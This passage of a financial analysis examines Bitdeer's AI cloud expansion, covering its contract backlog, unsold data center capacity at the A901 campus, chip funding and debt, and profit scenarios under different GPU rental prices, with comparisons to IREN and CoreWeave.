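Even the lowest of these figures is more than six times the current run rate of $86 million. A901 could therefore greatly expand Bitdeer's AI business even if it earned far less per megawatt than A201. Its profitability would depend on what Bitdeer AI pays for the chips and the building.

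### The share of secured capacity under contract

Customers have committed to buy 9.5 MW at A102 and about 15.2 MW at A201, for a total of 24.7 MW. Bitdeer has signed for more sites, which has reduced the share of its secured capacity that has customers.

| Point in 2026 | Secured capacity (MW) | Share committed at A102 and A201 |
|---|---|---|
| Before A901 | 206.5 | 12% |
| After A901 | 273.5 | 9% |
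| Third-quarter results in November | About 332 | 7% |

These shares leave out customers of the GPUs already installed. Including that fleet's roughly 10 MW would raise the committed share of the 273.5 MW secured to about 13%. But much of that 10 MW is probably not part of the 273.5 MW, so the share is likely between 9% and 13%.

The backlog gives a similar result. A five-year contract is worth about $84 million per megawatt at A102 and $112 million at A201. At those values, the $2.9 billion backlog is equivalent to 26 to 34 MW, or 9% to 13% of 273.5 MW.

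About 249 MW would still need customers. At the same two rates, a $10 billion pipeline would cover roughly 90 to 120 MW, so even if Bitdeer AI signed every deal it is discussing, it would have more than half of the 249 MW left to sell. The deals could cover more capacity if they include a lot of hosting, which brings in much less per megawatt.

### Whether anyone has bought capacity at A901

The $2.9 billion backlog covers commitments up to September 30, so it cannot include a contract for A901 signed after Bitdeer AI secured the campus in October. Bitdeer published the figure in its September operating update on October 19 and repeated it with its third-quarter results on November 10. Insider Monkey's *Bitdeer (BTDR) Has a $2.9 Billion AI Cloud Backlog* still used the September total on November 25, but that doesn't rule out new contracts.

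Bitdeer's silence is better evidence that it has not signed a large contract for A901. It announced the first A102 contract while half of the building was still unsold, and the second 12 days later. A large A901 contract would matter even more to investors, so the company would probably have announced it. Bitdeer could still have signed a small one, or be waiting for a customer's permission to disclose a deal.

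A substantial sale would show clearly in a new backlog figure. Selling 10 MW of A901 for five years would add about $840 million at A102's rate, raising the backlog by almost 30%. Selling the whole campus would add $5.6 billion at that rate, or $7.5 billion at A201's.

It would not be unusual for Bitdeer if A901 had no customers in December 2026. The company sold A102 and most of A201 four to seven months before it expected them to start operating. With the same lead time, A901's first sales would come between late 2026 and early 2027. However, A901 is more than twice the size of A102 and A201 combined, so Bitdeer AI needs many more customers or much larger ones.

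### How reliable the demand is

On August 19, Bitdeer AI was discussing deals for about 24.5 MW worth more than $2 billion. By September 29, it had signed the second A102 contract and the A201 agreements, which together cover about 20 MW and $2.1 billion. If these were the same deals, Bitdeer AI signed contracts for most of the capacity under discussion within six weeks.

The pipeline has grown even faster. The Datatech Times reported that it had passed $7 billion by mid-September, and it later exceeded $10 billion. But some of that growth may reflect Bitdeer AI having more space to offer, which lets it discuss larger deals even if demand has not changed. In August, the 24.5 MW under discussion was close to the 26.5 MW it had left to sell at A102 and A201. The $7 billion figure came with the announcement of A202, which added 65.1 MW.

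Several providers can also count the same customer in their pipelines. The first A102 buyer ran a competitive process, so other providers probably counted that contract until Bitdeer AI won it. A $10 billion pipeline shows that customers are interested, but not how many of them will choose Bitdeer AI.

Signed contracts are much stronger evidence, but as Bitdeer acknowledged, according to EconoTimes, they still depend on both sides doing what they promised.

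A delay is probably the most immediate risk. Bitdeer expects A102 to both receive power and start earning revenue in the first quarter of 2027. If installing the equipment takes three months, as planned at A201, revenue may not start until the second quarter. A three-month delay at A201 would postpone about $85 million, more than four times Bitdeer's third-quarter AI cloud revenue. That money would be lost rather than postponed if the contract had a fixed end date, and a long delay might let the customer cancel.

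A customer default would do more damage because the backlog is concentrated. A201 accounts for about 59% of it and A102 for another 28%. If one company made most of the A201 commitments, its failure could remove around half of Bitdeer AI's expected revenue. Bitdeer AI could rent the GPUs to someone else, but perhaps at a much lower price.

Even customers with good credit may try to renegotiate if the market price falls well below the $6.00 an hour they agreed to pay. If the market price of a GB300 falls to $3.00 an hour by 2029, the A201 customers would be paying about $170 million a year more than the market price. They might ask for a discount in exchange for a longer contract, and Bitdeer AI might accept to avoid a dispute over its largest source of revenue.

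## Who pays for the chips and what could go wrong

Filling A901 with GB300 racks would cost about $1.9 billion, roughly nine times the cash Bitdeer held at the end of September 2026. The company plans to pay for its AI chips with customer prepayments, operating cash flow and loans secured by signed contracts. Without customers, A901 would bring in no prepayments and provide no contracts to borrow against, but Bitdeer would probably still owe the operator for the building.

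### What Bitdeer AI still has to buy

Bitdeer AI is renting A901, so it avoids paying for the land, the building, the grid connection and most of the cooling equipment. A mid-range data center of this size would cost about $965 million in Singapore. Malaysia is cheaper, but Bitdeer AI is still likely to save several hundred million dollars.

In return, Bitdeer AI pays the operator a fee, which would be about $130 million a year at the price Bitdeer charges its own tenant in Norway. SemiAnalysis expected Bitdeer to build at its site in Massillon, Ohio, and rent out the space at 10% to 15% above cost. If A901's operator charges a similar markup, $12 million to $17 million of the annual fee is profit that Bitdeer AI would have kept in its own building.

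Bitdeer AI still has to buy the racks and the network that connects them. Nvidia does not publish a price for the GB300 NVL72, so the best guide to the cost is a purchase by another bitcoin miner, IREN of Australia. In November 2025, IREN agreed to pay Dell about $5.8 billion, or about $29 million per megawatt, for GB300 GPUs and related equipment to fill 200 MW of IT capacity in Texas.

At the same price, equipment for A901's 67 MW would cost about $1.94 billion, or $4.9 million for each of the roughly 395 racks it could hold. The per-rack figure includes a share of the network and other support equipment, so it is higher than the price of a rack alone. The estimate is a year old, and Bitdeer may pay more because it buys in smaller quantities. A 20% difference in price would change the total by about $390 million, as much as three years of the estimated facility fee.

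### How the funding plan works

The customer pays part of the contract price before service starts, and Bitdeer uses the money to help buy racks. This prepayment is much like an interest-free loan that Bitdeer repays in computing services. Bitdeer records it as deferred revenue, a debt to the customer, until it supplies the service.

In its August announcement, Bitdeer said it tries to structure AI cloud contracts so that prepayments cover more than half of the related capital expenditure. At IREN's price, the equipment for A102 would cost about $275 million. Half of that is about $140 million, or 17% of the $800 million that customers have agreed to pay over five years. That deposit would be large but plausible, since IREN's customer agreed to prepay 20%.

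Bitdeer describes this policy only as something it "seeks" to do "as a general matter", and does not say how much the A102 customers have paid. At the end of June, before it signed those contracts, the whole company had $115 million of deferred revenue, down slightly from six months earlier. If A102 and A201 follow the policy, that balance should rise by hundreds of millions of dollars.

A customer that prepays could also lose money if Bitdeer failed before delivering the service, unless the contract gave the customer a claim on the equipment or a bank guarantee. Customers with good credit and a choice of providers are likely to ask for such protection or prepay less.

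Loans secured by contracts would cover much of the rest. The lender usually takes a claim on the racks and on the customer's payments, so the interest rate depends heavily on how likely the customer is to pay. A company with weak finances can therefore borrow more cheaply if its customer is financially strong. Unsold capacity has no contract to borrow against, so Bitdeer would have to fund it another way.

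If A901 sold out and prepayments covered exactly half of the equipment, Bitdeer would still need about $970 million. It needs money sooner for its existing contracts, in which customers have committed to about 25 MW at A102 and A201. That capacity requires roughly $720 million of equipment. Even if customers prepaid half, Bitdeer would have to find about $360 million, mostly by April 2027, when A201 is due to go live. It may already have paid for some of this equipment.

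### Bitdeer's own money

Bitdeer had $213.7 million in cash, including restricted cash, on September 30, 2026, according to Griffin's *Bitdeer (NASDAQ: BTDR) revenue jumps 89% but gross margin falls and net loss widens* (2026). Three months earlier it had $496.3 million, so its cash fell by about $283 million in one quarter.

Bitdeer's net loss for the quarter was $125.5 million, and its gross margin was 3.4%. Adjusted EBITDA, which excludes interest, taxes, depreciation and several other items, rose to $69.6 million. If interest cost about $32 million, as in the second quarter, roughly $37 million remained. The fee for a full A901 could use $32 million of that each quarter.

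News reports compared the third-quarter loss with a loss of $30.1 million a year earlier, but that earlier figure had been restated under new accounting rules. In November 2025, the financial news site Parameter reported a loss of $266.7 million for the same quarter, due mostly to a revaluation of Bitdeer's convertible debt. Bitdeer switched from international to US accounting rules in January 2026, which reduced the old loss to $30.1 million. The fall in gross margin is better evidence of how the business is doing, because revaluing debt does not affect it.

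The second-quarter accounts show how Bitdeer has been paying its bills.

| Second quarter of 2026 | Effect on cash ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Operating activities | −158.5 |
| Sales of digital assets | +195.5 |
| Capital expenditure | −266.0 |
| New shares, after costs | +456.7 |
| Loans and other items | −29.1 |
| Change in cash | +198.6 |

The first row makes the mining business look worse than it is, because Bitdeer pays for electricity in cash but earns bitcoin, and it records sales of that bitcoin separately, as an investing activity. The first two rows total $37 million, a better measure of the cash its existing business produced. That figure may still be too high, because Bitdeer also borrows bitcoin and may have sold some of what it borrowed.

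Capital expenditure was seven times that amount, and more than half of it went into making mining machines. Bitdeer covered the gap by selling shares, without which its cash would have fallen by $258 million, about as much as it fell in the third quarter.

Selling shares has become a more expensive way for Bitdeer to raise money. Parameter put its share price at $17.65 after the company reported results in November 2025. By August 19, 2026, it was $9.63, according to The Energy Mag, even after a 7% rise on news of the first A102 contract. Raising $970 million at that price would take about 100 million new shares, equal to 37% of the shares in issue at the end of June.

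Bitdeer also had $1.8 billion of borrowings at the end of June. About $630 million came from a related party, a lender connected to the company or its management, and $491 million of that was due within a year. Much of the rest is convertible notes, which lenders can exchange for shares. Bitdeer's interest expense in the second quarter equaled an annual rate of about 7% on its borrowings.

Bitdeer also has to divide its money between A901 and its other projects, including the Tydal data center, which still needed about $500 million in August. It could borrow against the Tydal lease or replace its related-party loans with new ones, but doing all of this while buying AI racks would be difficult with $213.7 million in cash. Griffin reports that OptimistFi, a stock research service, argues that Bitdeer has to turn its sites into lasting gross profit before capital spending overwhelms its shareholders.

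### A one-year profit estimate

The basic calculation for A901 is:

Yearly profit = (revenue per MW × 67 MW × share sold) − facility fee − electricity − chip depreciation

The example below uses these assumptions:

- **Revenue:** $16.8 million per megawatt per year, the rate at A102. The full campus would bring in about $1,130 million.
- **Facility fee:** $130 million a year for all 67 MW, even if part of the campus is empty.
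- **Electricity:** $82 million at full use, including cooling and other overhead, and half as much if customers rent half the campus.
- **Depreciation:** $1,940 million of equipment, written off evenly over five years, or about $390 million a year.

Bitdeer would pay the cash for the equipment much earlier, when it buys the racks.

The result at half capacity depends on how many racks Bitdeer AI has bought. The company says it waits for contracts before buying GPUs, so the table includes a case in which it equips only the capacity it has sold.

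| $ million a year | Fully sold | Half sold, half equipped | Half sold, fully equipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,130 | 565 | 565 |
| Facility fee | −130 | −130 | −130 |
| Electricity | −82 | −41 | −41 |
| Depreciation | −390 | −195 | −390 |
| Profit | 528 | 199 | 4 |

If Bitdeer AI filled the whole campus with racks, it would have to sell about 50% of the capacity to break even. If it bought racks only for signed customers, it would have to sell about 20%. With no customers, its policy of waiting to buy GPUs would limit its loss to about $130 million a year on an empty building, compared with about $520 million on a fully equipped one.

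These profits leave out staff, repairs, software, taxes and interest. Borrowing $970 million at 7% would add about $68 million in interest in the first year and raise the break-even share for a fully equipped campus to 56%. The estimate may also count some electricity twice, because the facility fee is based on a Norwegian rent that covers some running costs.

Bitdeer's current AI business has a margin far below the 47% in the fully sold case. In the second quarter, costs excluding depreciation and share-based pay were 88% of AI cloud revenue. Those costs may fall as a share of revenue at a large site with a single type of rack, but Bitdeer has not yet run such a site.

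Prepayments also bring in cash before the revenue is recorded. If customers paid $970 million in advance, about $194 million of the revenue recorded in each of the next five years would bring in no new cash. A fully sold A901 would still produce about $720 million in cash a year before interest and the costs left out above, enough to repay the other $970 million in less than two years. On these assumptions, lenders would face little risk, so the price customers pay and the share of the campus they rent matter far more than the exact loan terms.

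### Lower prices and faster aging

The example uses the price from A102, but there is good reason to test a lower one. Behind IREN's purchase from Dell was a five-year, $9.7 billion contract with Microsoft. For 200 MW of capacity, that is $9.7 million per megawatt per year, or about $2.60 per GPU-hour, assuming the same number of GPUs per megawatt as A201. A102's customers agreed to pay about $4.50 per GPU-hour and A201's about $6.00.

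Bitdeer's plans from that time suggest a similar price. Parameter reported that Bitdeer was aiming for more than $2 billion of annual AI revenue by 2026 from 200 MW of power, or about $10 million per megawatt. It has fallen far short of that target. Prices may have risen over the following year, and Microsoft probably got a discount for buying so much. But if the high prices at A102 and A201 are due to a shortage, they may fall before Bitdeer AI sells most of A901.

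| Price basis | Revenue if fully sold ($ million) | Profit if fully sold ($ million) | Profit if half sold, fully equipped ($ million) | Break-even share, fully equipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A201 contracts | 1,500 | 898 | 189 | 37% |
| A102 contracts | 1,130 | 528 | 4 | 50% |
| IREN's Microsoft contract | 650 | 48 | −236 | 92% |
| Bitdeer AI's installed fleet | 600 | −2 | −261 | About 100% |

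At the price Microsoft pays IREN, A901 would have to be almost full to cover these costs, and interest could wipe out the remaining profit. Buying racks only for signed customers would lower the break-even share to 73%, a much smaller improvement than at A102's price. This approach protects Bitdeer AI against empty racks but helps little if customers pay too low a price.

A signed contract protects Bitdeer AI from falling prices for as long as the customer keeps paying, but the unsold part of A901 is still exposed to them. If Bitdeer AI sold half the campus at A102's price and the other half later at IREN's, its yearly profit would be about $288 million, a little over half the profit from selling all of it at A102's price.

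The five-year life of the chips is also an assumption. If GB300 racks lost nearly all their value in three years, depreciation would rise to about $650 million a year, and the annual profit from a full A901 at A102's price would fall to about $270 million. If that loss took six years, depreciation would be about $320 million a year and annual profit almost $600 million.

A customer that has promised to rent a GB300 for five years normally has to keep paying even after better chips appear, so faster obsolescence mainly hurts Bitdeer AI when it looks for new customers. Physical wear can also affect existing contracts, because racks that fail early can interrupt service and may need replacing at Bitdeer's expense.

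### Ten years of rent and five-year customers

If A901 filled up in mid-2027 with customers on five-year contracts, those contracts would end in mid-2032. Bitdeer AI would still have about five years left on its agreement for the building.

If the fee rises by 3% a year, as the Tydal rent appears to, Bitdeer AI would pay about $690 million in the first five years of the agreement and $800 million in the next five. Nobody has committed to renting computing at A901 in those later years.

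Bitdeer AI could keep renting out the old racks. By then it would have written off their full cost, so the rent from each GPU would only have to cover the building and electricity. In the sixth year that would be about $233 million for the campus, or just over 90 cents per GPU-hour if customers rented every chip. Five-year-old GB300s might earn that much, especially from customers who don't need the fastest chips. But newer chips will do far more work with the same electricity, and an old rack takes up scarce power that a new one could use.

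Replacing the racks would require another large purchase partway through the building agreement. New customers could help pay for it with prepayments, as the first customers are meant to. They would probably also want contracts of about five years. If Bitdeer AI installed the new racks slowly and could not renew the building agreement, the last of these contracts would run past the agreement's end.

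A 10-year agreement protects Bitdeer AI from losing the site after five years and gives it somewhere to put new racks without finding another building. If data center space became scarce in Malaysia, a fee agreed in 2026 could be below the market rate in 2032. In a surplus, new competitors could rent similar space for less than Bitdeer AI pays.

The mismatch matters sooner if the racks are late. At $130 million a year, each month the campus sits empty costs about $11 million. A six-month wait for US export licenses could cost about $65 million, even if customers were ready to start.

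### Does Bitdeer wait for customers?

Bitdeer signed for A901, and then for A103, while most of its secured capacity had no customers. In response to concerns about overbuilding, Bitdeer says it develops data center capacity "consistent with contracted demand". A901 fits better with the legal notice in its August announcement, which describes developing buildings "ahead of demand" and waiting for contracts only before buying GPUs.

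The company has been more cautious about buying chips. Customers' commitments at A102 and A201 require about 145 GB300 racks. By October, Bitdeer had procured "more than 100", so it seems to have bought few racks without committed customers.

Signing for buildings first makes commercial sense because a customer that needs thousands of GPUs in early 2027 cannot wait for a new data center, and Bitdeer AI could not have promised A901 to anyone without first securing it. Michael Potter, Bitdeer's chief financial officer, has presented the A102 contract as proof that the company can find customers before a site receives power. A901 could still meet that standard if Bitdeer AI sells much of the site's capacity by early 2027.

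Each agreement adds to the cost of being early. If Bitdeer paid the Tydal price at A201, A202, A901 and A103, the four sites would cost about $400 million a year once all were open, compared with Bitdeer's gross profit of $10.8 million in the third quarter.

### How two other former miners fund their chips

IREN took less risk with its Microsoft contract than Bitdeer AI has taken at A901, because IREN had a buyer for the whole 200 MW when it ordered the chips.

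| | IREN's Microsoft contract | Bitdeer AI at A901 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 200 MW | 67 MW |
| Customer at signing | Microsoft | None announced |
| Building | IREN builds and owns it | Bitdeer AI rents it for 10 years |
| Equipment cost | About $5.8 billion | About $1.9 billion, estimated |
| Expected prepayment | About a third of equipment cost | More than half, under Bitdeer's general policy |

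Microsoft's 20% prepayment is about $1.9 billion. In February 2026, IREN said it had arranged another $3.6 billion of financing for the GPUs. Together these cover about 95% of the equipment bill, so IREN needed little of its own money for the chips. It still had to pay for the buildings, a cost that Bitdeer AI avoids at A901.

Bitdeer's contracts are better than IREN's on paper, because Bitdeer expects larger prepayments relative to its equipment costs and its customers have agreed to much higher prices. But IREN's customer is Microsoft, one of the safest a lender could ask for, while Bitdeer has not named the companies behind its A102 and A201 contracts. Lenders will see the names, and the interest rates they offer will give some indication of how creditworthy those customers are.

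CoreWeave, which began by mining the cryptocurrency ether, runs this kind of business at a much larger scale. Its revenue reached $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.37 billion a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave beats quarterly revenue estimates as AI demand defies growing doubts* (2026). It has never made a profit, but its chief executive, Mike Intrator, said its backlog more than covered its debts.

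Bitdeer's $2.9 billion backlog is about 1.6 times the $1.8 billion it had borrowed by June, so it could make a similar argument, but much of that revenue has to pay for chips, buildings and electricity. At the margins estimated for a full site at A102's or A201's prices, the backlog would leave about $1.4 billion to $1.7 billion over its full length, which is less than Bitdeer had borrowed.
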